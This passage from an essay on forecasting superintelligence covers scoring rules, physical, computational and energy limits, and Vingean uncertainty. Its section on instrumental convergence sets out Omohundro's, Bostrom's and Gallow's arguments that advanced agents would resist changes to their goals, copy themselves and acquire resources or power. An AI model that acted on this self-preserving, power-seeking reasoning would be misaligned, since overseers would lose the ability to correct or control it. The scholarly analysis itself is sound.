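A fair score for ranges has to penalize width as well as misses. It should also be proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) dates the development of such rules into a general method to the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

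Gneiting and Raftery (2007) described a proper rule for ranges, the interval score, in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*. Suppose a forecaster states a range from $l$ to $u$ and is confident to the degree $1-\alpha$ that the result $x$ will fall inside it. Written as a penalty, so that lower is better, the score is

$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-x,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(x-u,\,0)$$

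The first term is the width of the range. The other two are zero if the result falls inside the range. If it falls outside, the penalty is the distance of the miss multiplied by $2/\alpha$. At 90 percent confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each point of a miss adds 20 to the penalty.

Suppose forecasters give 90 percent ranges for the yearly growth of the world economy after a singularity. A cautious forecaster says 0 to 40 percent, and she scores 40 if growth falls anywhere in that range. Another expects the world to carry on much as before and says 2 to 5 percent. He scores 3 if growth turns out to be 3 percent, but if it is 20 percent, he misses by 15 points and scores 3 + 20 × 15 = 303.

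| Range stated | Score if growth is 3% | Score if growth is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40% | 40 | 40 |
| 2 to 5% | 3 | 303 |
| 2 to 20% | 18 | 18 |

If those two results are the only possible ones and 20 percent growth has probability $p$, the narrow range has an expected score of $3 + 300p$. When $p$ is greater than 37/300, or about 12 percent, this exceeds the very wide range's score of 40, so the very wide range is the better forecast.

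A different range can score better than either. Raising the top of a range by one percentage point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 20 points whenever growth exceeds the new top. This is worthwhile as long as growth has more than a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the top, so a forecaster stops at the level she gives growth a 5 percent chance of exceeding. The same reasoning sets the bottom, which leaves 90 percent of her probability inside the range. Here, 2 to 20 percent beats 2 to 5 percent if the chance of 20 percent growth is above 5 percent, and it always beats 0 to 40 percent.

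Gneiting and Raftery showed by simulation that one forecaster's ranges can be narrower on average than another's, contain the result about as often, and still be worse. They generated 100,000 steps of an artificial series with changing volatility and compared three methods of giving a 95 percent range for the next value. All three methods' ranges contained the value about 95 percent of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges averaged 3.79 units, against 4.00 for the best-scoring method, but scored about 11 percent worse because its ranges shrank to nothing when the series was most volatile. An economic forecaster could similarly have a good record in ordinary years and give equally narrow ranges for the year in which machines take over research.

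The interval score is a limited test of forecasts about a singularity, because nobody can calculate it until the result is in, and one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's calibration. Before the event, it can only help a forecaster choose a range that fits her own probabilities. The score also depends on the units. For a quantity that might change a thousandfold, raw widths become so large that forecasters usually do better to score the logarithm.

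### Limits from physics

In 1998 some people argued that superintelligences could do anything the laws of physics allow, so there was no point in thinking about their future. Nielsen replied that even if this were true, much work would remain, because nobody understands very well what the laws of physics allow.

One of his examples was Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and several reasons to reject it. In his other example, two groups of researchers showed in 1982 that quantum mechanics forbids any machine that copies an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. A forecaster can therefore learn more about the limits on a superintelligence without discovering new physics or learning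 anything about its mind.

The energy efficiency of computers has a limit of this sort. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ must release at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A civilisation that ran room-temperature computers on all the sunlight that reaches the Earth could erase at most about $6 \times 10^{37}$ bits a second, regardless of who wrote the software. But colder computers can erase more bits with the same energy, and the limit does not apply to reversible computers, which avoid erasing anything.

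*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), written by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, collects limits like these. Physics also limits how much information fits into a finite space with finite energy, and how fast anything can compute. Some of the paper's other limits are less absolute but closer to daily life. Weather, living bodies and economies change at their own speed, so experiments on them take time unless a precise enough simulation can replace the experiment. For instance, to see whether a treatment given at 40 keeps people alive past 100, researchers would have to wait sixty years. A superintelligence might avoid the wait by finding an early sign in the blood that predicts the result. Because there may be ways around limits of this kind, a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each.

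### Limits from mathematics

Nielsen also used a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the solver gets a short description of an enormous logic circuit and must find its output. Ordinary computers can always find the answer given enough time, but mathematicians have proved that no general method lets them do it efficiently, and the time needed can become hopelessly long even for inputs of modest size. Nielsen believed that the proof also covered quantum computers. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard for quantum computers, though most specialists expect that it is.

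Computer scientists rely on far more limits than they have proved. One example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each mentioning at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to $2^n$ attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which is that for some constant $\varepsilon$ greater than zero, no algorithm can solve every case in about $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. If this is true, better algorithms might reduce the exponent to some fixed fraction of $n$, but they could not keep reducing that fraction towards zero. Hundreds of papers have used the hypothesis to derive limits for other problems.

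On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows like $n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which is a fraction of $n$ that shrinks extremely slowly. According to the Czech report *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz), the proof-checking program Lean had verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result that still refutes the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were helping to organise an independent review. In November, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still described the refutations as claims.

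If the claims hold, the boundary has moved, but not very far. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) treats the hypothesis as false and returns to a weaker conjecture from 1990. That conjecture rules out only algorithms whose exponent is the problem's size raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms are not that fast. The paper proves that many of the limits derived from the hypothesis also follow from the 1990 conjecture, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

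The practical limit has hardly changed. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem has to be before the Anthropic algorithm overtakes the best existing methods. For general 3-SAT his estimate, even after he had improved the algorithm, was about $2^{8.6 \times 10^9}$ variables. In an easier case, with as many conditions as variables, he got it down to about $2^{420}$. The observable universe has roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so nobody will ever write down a problem of either size. (His paper is a preprint, which he wrote with the help of Anthropic's models.)

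This case shows the risk of overconfidence. Anyone who had been 99 percent confident in the exponential time hypothesis would probably have been wrong. They would also have had less excuse than it seems, since Williams told AFP, in an interview carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that he had long publicly doubted it. The 1990 conjecture was always the safer forecast, because it follows from the stronger hypothesis and can be true even if that hypothesis is false. A forecaster who had predicted only that no program would quickly solve every large 3-SAT problem has not been proved wrong so far.

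Limits on computation also restrict achievement less than people tend to assume. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits usually concern the worst case, while approximate methods often do well on the cases that come up in practice. An airline, for example, can use a timetable that is within 1 percent of perfect.

There is also a formal ceiling on intelligence in general. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring an agent $\pi$ by its average success over all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

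$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent $\pi$ can expect in the environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Simpler environments count for more, so one that needs a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one that needs a 20-bit program.

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so any real machine, including a superintelligence, can only approach it from below.

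The theory behind AIXI implies a limit on how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence. If a lock has a random 40-digit combination and a superintelligence knows nothing else about it, its first guess has one chance in $10^{40}$ of being right, the same as anybody's. This limit applies only to the problem as stated, and a clever agent may be able to get around it, for example by drilling through the lock.

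AIXI is of limited use as a guide to the actual future because its ceiling applies to an average over all computable worlds, and people care about the one they live in. A specialised program can beat AIXI in a particular setting. For example, a chess program could beat it in their first game. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that critics may find the average irrelevant. The theory also does not show how close any buildable machine could get to the ceiling.

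### What engineers can already analyse

The limits so far are all upper bounds on capability. The engineer Eric Drexler looked for lower bounds, using a method he called exploratory engineering. The designer takes a machine that nobody can build yet, uses only well-understood physics, leaves generous safety margins, and calculates how the machine would perform. If the calculation is right, the best possible technology is at least that good.

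In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler applied this to machines built with atomic precision. His designs included a mechanical computer that used tiny sliding rods in place of transistors. He expected electronic devices to be faster, but chose rods because they were easier to analyse. For a lower bound, being able to check the design mattered more than finding the best one.

Rocketry had gone through something similar. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how much speed a rocket gains from burning its fuel:

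$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn. Exhaust from burning hydrogen in oxygen can reach about 4.5 kilometres a second. Getting into orbit takes about 9.5, including losses on the way up, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh roughly eight times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but not absurd, and dropping empty stages makes it easier. So the equation gave people good reason to think that spaceflight was possible half a century before Sputnik. It gave them no way of knowing that the Soviet Union would get there first, or that it would happen in 1957.

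A lower bound of this kind is easy to misread. Let $C^*$ be the best performance that any technology could ever reach, $L$ the performance of the exploratory design, and $U$ the limit from physics. Then

$$L \le C^* \le U$$

What people have built by some date is also at most $U$, but it may be worse than $L$, because they may have chosen not to build the design, or a war may have stopped them. Exploratory engineering therefore adds to the list of things that might happen without making any of them certain.

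The bound's reliability also depends on how completely the designer has identified possible problems. An engineer who overlooks one chemical effect may calculate the performance of a machine that is impossible to build. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that machines could not assemble molecules atom by atom because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that his proposals did not use such fingers. Nobody has built the machines that would settle the dispute.

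### How long could energy use keep growing?

Energy is a good case for a worked boundary, because any civilisation needs it and physicists can measure the supply. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. People use roughly 19 terawatts, counting every fuel. The supply is therefore about 9,000 times as large as present use. If use grows by a fraction $g$ each year, it catches up with the sunlight after

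$$t = \frac{\ln 9000}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. The Sun as a whole puts out about two billion times as much power as the Earth receives, and the same formula gives the date for that limit as well.

| Growth in energy use | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | about 300 | about 1,000 |
| 30% a year | about 35 | about 120 |
| Doubling every year | about 13 | about 44 |

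Errors in the inputs change these dates surprisingly little. If the true supply were half as large, the date would come one doubling time sooner, which is 23 years at 3 percent growth and less than 3 years at 30 percent. Faster growth makes the date easier to estimate, though it makes most other things about the period harder to predict.

The result is a conditional forecast. If energy use grows by 30 percent a year from now on, then within about forty years either growth will slow or civilisation will draw on something other than the sunlight that falls on the Earth. It could build collectors in space or fusion reactors on the ground, but the reactors would warm the planet, since almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Extra heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would raise its temperature by about two-thirds of a degree Celsius before any feedbacks. That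 is some 60 times today's energy use, which 30 percent growth would reach in about 16 years. Growth would reach this boundary sooner than the sunlight one, but the boundary is weaker because it only stops growth if whoever is in charge minds the heat.

Exponential growth cannot continue for long even if a civilisation leaves the solar system. A civilisation that expands from the Earth at the speed of light reaches a sphere whose volume increases with the cube of time. After $t$ years the volume grows at a rate of $3/t$ per year, which is 3 percent after one century and 0.3 percent after ten centuries. If energy sources are spread roughly evenly through space, no constant rate of growth can last.

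The calculation doesn't show who would own the energy. If all the sunlight reaching the Earth were divided equally among the people alive today, each would get about 21 megawatts, roughly 9,000 times what the average person uses now. The total would be the same if one company or one machine controlled the whole supply and everybody else got nothing. The energy limit also doesn't set a limit on income, because people may learn to get more value out of each joule. Economic bottlenecks could stop growth long before it reaches the energy limit.

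### Is a safe boundary an empty one?

A sceptic might accept all this but say that forecasting a boundary is useless, because nobody was planning to exceed the speed of light and people learn nothing from a forecast that cannot be wrong.

How much a boundary teaches depends on what its audience believed beforehand. In the units of information theory, someone who learns that the future lies in a set $B$ gains

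$$-\log_2 P(B)$$

bits, where $P(B)$ is the probability she gave to it before. If she was already 99 percent sure, she gains about 0.01 bits, and the sceptic is right. If she had given it only a 25 percent chance, she gains 2 bits. The same boundary can be trivial to a physicist and a real surprise to an investor.

So a boundary is informative if it excludes something that people believe. For example, the energy limit means that anyone who expects the world's energy use to grow by 30 percent a year until 2100 must also believe that civilisation will find other sources within a few decades, though they may not have noticed this. The limits on generation time and signal speed also exclude Solomonoff's schedule, in which computers become infinitely fast at the end of year four.

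A boundary can also be worth stating because it would change a decision, even if nobody disputes it. Suppose a government launches a self-copying probe at 99 percent of the speed of light, then regrets it ten years later and radios the probe to stop. The signal gains only one light-year per century on the probe, so it catches up 1,000 years after the launch, and by then the probe may have copied itself many times. No future intelligence can make the signal travel faster. Everyone involved may have known that nothing travels faster than light without realising that this made the launch practically irreversible.

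The sceptic has a stronger case on the questions that people argue about most. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from their list of limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the pre-industrial climate. No known law of physics rules out a cure for ageing, but nobody has produced a design for one that engineers could check with present knowledge, as they could check Tsiolkovsky's rocket. Likewise, physics does not exclude most of the things that people hope or fear a superintelligence will do, but exploratory engineering cannot establish that they are possible.

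## Can anyone predict what a smarter mind will achieve?

People often predict that someone else will solve a problem they could not solve themselves. A patient who has no idea how to remove an appendix can be nearly certain that the surgeon will succeed. In the same way, we might be able to predict some of what a superintelligence will achieve, even though nobody today could work out its methods. We would need to know its goals and how good it is at achieving them.

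### Moves and results

The strong event horizon claim relies on the Deep Blue argument, which holds that anyone who could predict all of the computer's moves could match it by playing them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, limits this argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. Tic-tac-toe falls outside that limit because a child who has learned it properly can draw against anybody, including a superintelligence.

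A reader of the entry objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict its moves exactly. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle therefore still applies to forecasters with limited time. Forecasters before the singularity also have no program to work through.

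The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the argument into a proof by contradiction. As Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets it out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

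Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a superintelligence will take, even if they know its final goals. This is a weak result, because a single wrong prediction is enough to make it true. It would hold even if a person foresaw 99 of a superintelligence's 100 decisions and missed only the brilliant one. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance and can often predict the overall result. He notes that the developers of Deep Blue knew it would try to win.

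Yampolskiy also says that unpredictability will forever make 100 percent safe AI impossible, but the proof does not establish this. A programmer can prove that a chess program will only ever make legal moves without being able to predict any of them. That is a boundary forecast, and it covers every move the program could choose. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers don't need a method that works for every program if they can write a program that is easy to check. The real world, however, has no rules that separate safe actions from unsafe ones as clearly as the rules of chess separate legal moves from illegal ones. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody can guarantee safety, but he would need a different argument to show it.

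### What a spectator knows

White has exactly 20 legal moves at the start of a chess game. A spectator who knows only the rules could give each of them a probability of 5 percent. He would be perfectly calibrated and have no idea what was coming. But suppose he has also looked up the players' Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from past results. A player rated $d$ points above her opponent has an expected score of

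$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91 percent, and a lead of 800 gives about 99 percent. (Players 800 points apart seldom meet, so the second number relies more on the formula than on actual games.)

The spectator's uncertainty about the first move is $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits. If we ignore draws, his uncertainty about who will win the game with the 800-point rating gap is only 0.08 bits. Arbital calls this state of mind *Vingean uncertainty*. As an agent becomes more capable, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

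Confidence about who will win comes from knowing that one player is much stronger. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a lecture from the University at Buffalo. A player rated about 58 points above an opponent would get that score on average, though six games are far too few to measure a difference in strength. A spectator who believed beforehand that the two were that closely matched should not have been confident about who would win.

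Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the probabilities that a spectator would assign to Deep Blue's moves in the same position. The spectator therefore has the same expectations about either player's next move. But if he played them himself, he would expect to lose to Deep Blue but not to RandomBlue.

To see how this is possible, imagine a game with ten critical turns. On each of them, two moves look equally good to the spectator, but one keeps a winning position and the other throws it away. He gives each move 50 percent, whoever is playing. RandomBlue effectively tosses a coin, so its chance of getting all ten right is

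$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

We can suppose that Deep Blue calculates far enough ahead to get all ten right. The spectator doesn't know which move is good, but he knows Deep Blue will choose it. His probabilities for the individual moves leave out this connection between Deep Blue's choice and the quality of the move.

A spectator with unlimited time could work out from the rules of chess which move was good. He would then predict Deep Blue's choice with certainty and would no longer assign its moves the same probabilities as RandomBlue's. So Vingean uncertainty arises because the spectator cannot work out everything that follows from what he already knows.

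If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that it has probably found something he missed, and his hopes of beating it fall. The same move from RandomBlue raises his hopes, because he concludes that the random draw produced a bad move.

### The drive to the airport

This kind of forecast is common outside chess. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You cannot predict each turn, but you are confident enough of the destination to have bought a plane ticket.

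One reader of the essay objected that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers either, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another reader replied that you could work out that the ball would reach the hole if you had the probability of every bounce, but to predict that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win as well as the probability of each of his moves.

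A third reader found none of this strange. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of a room for months, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat responds to whatever happens and pushes the temperature back toward 20°C. Drivers and chess players do the same with much harder problems. But a thermostat also fails predictably. On a cold enough night, the boiler runs constantly and the room still gets colder.

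To rely on your friend, you have to know that he wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. You also have to know what counts as success, which is obvious when catching a flight, and assume that nobody equally capable is trying to stop him. These conditions are much harder to apply to a whole society.

A society often has no single goal, even if every member has a clear one. Suppose a third of voters rank jobs first, then safety, then growth. Another third rank safety first, then growth, then jobs, and the rest rank growth first, then jobs, then safety. Two-thirds of voters prefer jobs to safety, two-thirds prefer safety to growth, and two-thirds prefer growth to jobs. These majority preferences form a cycle, so a forecaster can't identify one goal that the society is trying to achieve. If one superintelligence or a small group took control, there would again be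 a goal to identify, and the values of whoever took control might then shape the world for a very long time.

A society's competence is also hard to judge. Chess ratings are based on thousands of games, but there is no record of superintelligences running countries. A mind that is superhuman at mathematics might be mediocre at diplomacy, if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that AI will have an unfamiliar mix of strengths. Some tasks, perhaps including curing ageing, may be impossible for any mind.

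Success is easy to recognise in chess, where everyone agrees on what checkmate is. Yampolskiy points out that in many real cases people know the goal only in the abstract, such as "make the world better". Two historians could look at the same century and disagree about whether anyone had achieved that.

Even when success is clearly defined, predicting it leaves most of the outcome unknown. In chess, the forecast "White wins" is consistent with an enormous number of final positions. A spectator who cared only about one of White's pawns would learn very little from it, since strong players often sacrifice pawns. Similarly, most people want to know what will happen to their own jobs, towns or children after a singularity, and those may have little to do with what the superintelligence is trying to achieve.

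Rivals can ruin a forecast that passes every other test. A spectator who knows the goals and strength of two equally good chess programs still can't predict which will win. Top programs draw so often that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced positions. People can also get in each other's way unintentionally. If a thousand good drivers take the same road to the airport on the same afternoon, they may all miss their flights.

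The method works better on a narrow project than on a society. Suppose a government tells a superintelligence to get rid of malaria in one country, and nobody powerful objects. Success is easy to define, because the World Health Organization certifies a country as malaria-free after at least three consecutive years without local transmission. If the superintelligence has already eliminated several similar diseases, a forecaster could reasonably expect it to succeed. She could not predict whether it would use vaccines, altered mosquitoes or something nobody has thought of, or how else its approach would affect the country.

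### When nobody knows the goal

In 2012 Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. The third way is to predict that it will pursue things that are useful for nearly any goal, which is meant to work even if the forecaster knows almost nothing about its final goals.

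This idea originated with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) described tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) illustrated them with a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. If more resources would help it play better, it should try to get them. It should resist any change to its goal, because a machine with a different goal would play less chess. It should also improve its own algorithms, and copy itself if the copies would play more chess.

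In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis says that agents with very different goals would probably all try to survive, keep their present goals, become more intelligent, improve their technology and gain more resources. He thought this kind of prediction becomes more useful as the agent becomes smarter, because a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it.

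Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread into space relies on this reasoning. Once an agent can build a self-copying probe, one successful launch can eventually give it the resources of many galaxies. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to build defences for the planet and computers to plan its care. A modest goal would not necessarily stop an agent from using more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

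He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner, and it might not bother to become more intelligent if it could rely on good advice. (A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.) A superintelligence that arrived after others had claimed everything within reach might have nowhere to expand. Bostrom said that people do not yet fully understand how powerful rivals would change the argument. He did not claim that convergence makes behaviour easy to predict, since a superintelligence could pursue resources in ways that would never occur to us.

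Yampolskiy writes that instrumental goals are universal and that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, whereas Bostrom says only that many agents are likely to.

### Testing the thesis with random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts even Bostrom's version. He begins *Instrumental Divergence* by separating two claims that people often confuse, that a great deal of money or power would be useful to an agent and that the agent will try to get it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure.

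To test the second claim, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a complete mystery. A function $D$ gives each possible world $W$ a number for how well it satisfies her. She chooses the act $A$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(A) = \sum_W P_A(W)\,D(W)$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability of getting the world $W$ if she does $A$. Gallow then picks her desires at random. Before the draw, no world has a higher expected value for Sia than any other, and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes the rest.

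If Sia has only two options and we don't know her desires, we should give each a 50 percent chance of being the one she prefers, even if the options are seizing a continent's power stations and dancing the Macarena. This may look absurd, but it follows from the assumption that she could want anything, including to avoid power stations.

Some biases do appear in richer cases. With three or more options, Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. Gallow shows this by assuming that her liking for every world comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of $A$ then has a standard deviation of

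$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is $\sigma$ if the act has one certain result, and half that if it has four equally likely results, because good and bad results partly cancel out. The act with a certain result is therefore more likely to come out either best or worst. Gallow thinks this bias may count against self-improvement, because Sia could not be sure what she would choose with a better mind.

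Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom expected. Suppose she can either keep them and choose freely between two prizes, or change them in a way that would make her choose the first prize. If she changes them, she gets one possible world, but if she keeps them, she gets whichever of two other worlds she likes more. If how much she likes each of these three worlds is drawn from the same distribution, she will prefer to keep her desires two times out of three.

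The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia five different prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. The chance that she likes the first prize best is one in five, so four times out of five she should wait.

This closely resembles a bias towards power, but Gallow shows that the two can differ. In one example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Roulette may lead to many more choices, so other things being equal, a random Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis contains some grains of truth but is "mostly false".

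### How much do the objections damage the forecast?

Defenders have told Gallow that resources would cost a superintelligence so little that it would have no reason not to take them. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says its costs are low is assuming something about what it wants. This is a fair point against someone who claims to know nothing about its desires, but it has less force against a forecaster who knows, for example, that an agent wants to prove theorems and that more computers would help it prove more of them.

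The random draw is also an odd model of a goal. If desires are drawn at random, a Sia who adores a world with a million paperclips is no more likely than otherwise to enjoy one with a million and one. The goals people discuss, such as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, have more structure, which makes resources useful. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, because Bostrom's orthogonality thesis seems to suggest them, and he thinks it is reasonable to object that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. His result mainly weakens the claim that we can predict an agent's behaviour while knowing nothing about what it wants.

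Gallow also chooses the decisions that Sia faces, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all possible decisions. His roulette game shows that survival doesn't always go with having more future choices, but not how often this happens. A defender could say that in ordinary life agents make no choices once they are dead and few when they are poor.

Other philosophers have objected to parts of the thesis. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports Bostrom's conclusions about danger. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the claim that rational agents will preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it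 still has. For example, a chess machine that stopped caring about chess would not then be irrational for ignoring it.

A reader replied to the LessWrong post on the timing problem that we will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values. In symbols, such an agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $V_{t_0}$ is what the agent values now, at time $t_0$. A chess machine of this kind would count a future without chess as a loss, even if its future self wouldn't mind. Gallow's Sia judges the future in the same way, which is why she tends to keep her desires. The timing problem may therefore be a good argument about what rationality requires and still be a poor guide to the machines that people build.

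Agents can also want something only weakly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. A forecast that a superintelligence will acquire resources therefore leaves open how much it will take and what will happen to everyone else.

If there are many agents, the forecast can hold even if most of them don't want resources. Hutter expected agents that want more computing power to acquire it and spread. Suppose all agents start with equal shares, but only 1 percent want to expand, and those agents double their computing power every year while the others stand still. In under seven years, the expanders would own more than half of the total, even if Gallow is right about the typical agent. This would not happen if the other 99 percent noticed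 in time and stopped them, or if the supply of computers could not grow that fast.

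## How much can economics say about a world of automated work?

Most economists who study automation treat machines as capital that people own and use, and their models include only the motives of owners, workers and buyers. This lets them make conditional forecasts about growth, wages and wealth without knowing a superintelligence's goals, but the forecasts assume that people will still own the machines.

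### Two tasks

Suppose that building houses takes design and construction, that the two tasks count equally, and that neither can easily replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.5, then when construction becomes 1 percent dearer relative to design, builders cut the ratio of construction to design by only half a percent. Output is then the harmonic mean of the two quantities:

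$$Y = \frac{2}{1/x_1 + 1/x_2}$$

where $x_1$ is the amount of design and $x_2$ the amount of construction. If both start at 1, output is 1. If AI multiplies design by ten, output rises only to 1.8, and even unlimited design raises it only to 2. Better plans can save some construction work, but somebody still has to build the house.

| Design | Construction | Output | Share of spending on construction |
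|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If machines also take over construction, the cap disappears and output can grow as fast as the two tasks do. The same progress in AI design could therefore double output or contribute to runaway growth, depending on whether anyone can make robots that can do construction.

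The last column shows an effect the economist William Baumol described in 1967. Farming became far more productive, and its share of the economy shrank, because food got cheap and people spent their money on things that were still hard to produce.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the ceiling for any mix of tasks. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that now take a share $s$ of spending, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

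$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity, which has to be below 1. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely good software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Jones and Tonetti suppose that all the work people could do remotely on a computer comes to a third of the economy. Perfecting all of it would raise output by less than 20 percent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75.

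This boundary forecast holds no matter how capable the software is. Anyone who expects AI office workers alone to make the economy ten times larger must believe that the elasticity is at least 0.85 or that something else will change too. The second is a serious possibility, because superhuman designers would presumably design construction robots.

The elasticity itself is also uncertain. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider the related question of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that it does not do so easily, at least in the United States. But all of those estimates come from economies that needed workers, so the Lucas critique applies. Trammell and Patel accept the estimates for the past but expect advanced AI and robotics to make them obsolete.

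### From a ceiling to an explosion

Automation can come very close to complete without causing explosive growth. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives an example in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the human tasks dwindle but never run out. A hundred workers spread over fifty tasks is two per task, but over five tasks it is twenty, so people get more and more done on the tasks they still have. The economy settles into steady growth, and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income. But if machines take over tasks fast enough relative to the rate of investment, capital's share of income can go to 100 percent.

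Growth changes character when production no longer needs people at all. Output then depends only on the stock of machines $K$ and their productivity $A$:

$$Y = AK$$

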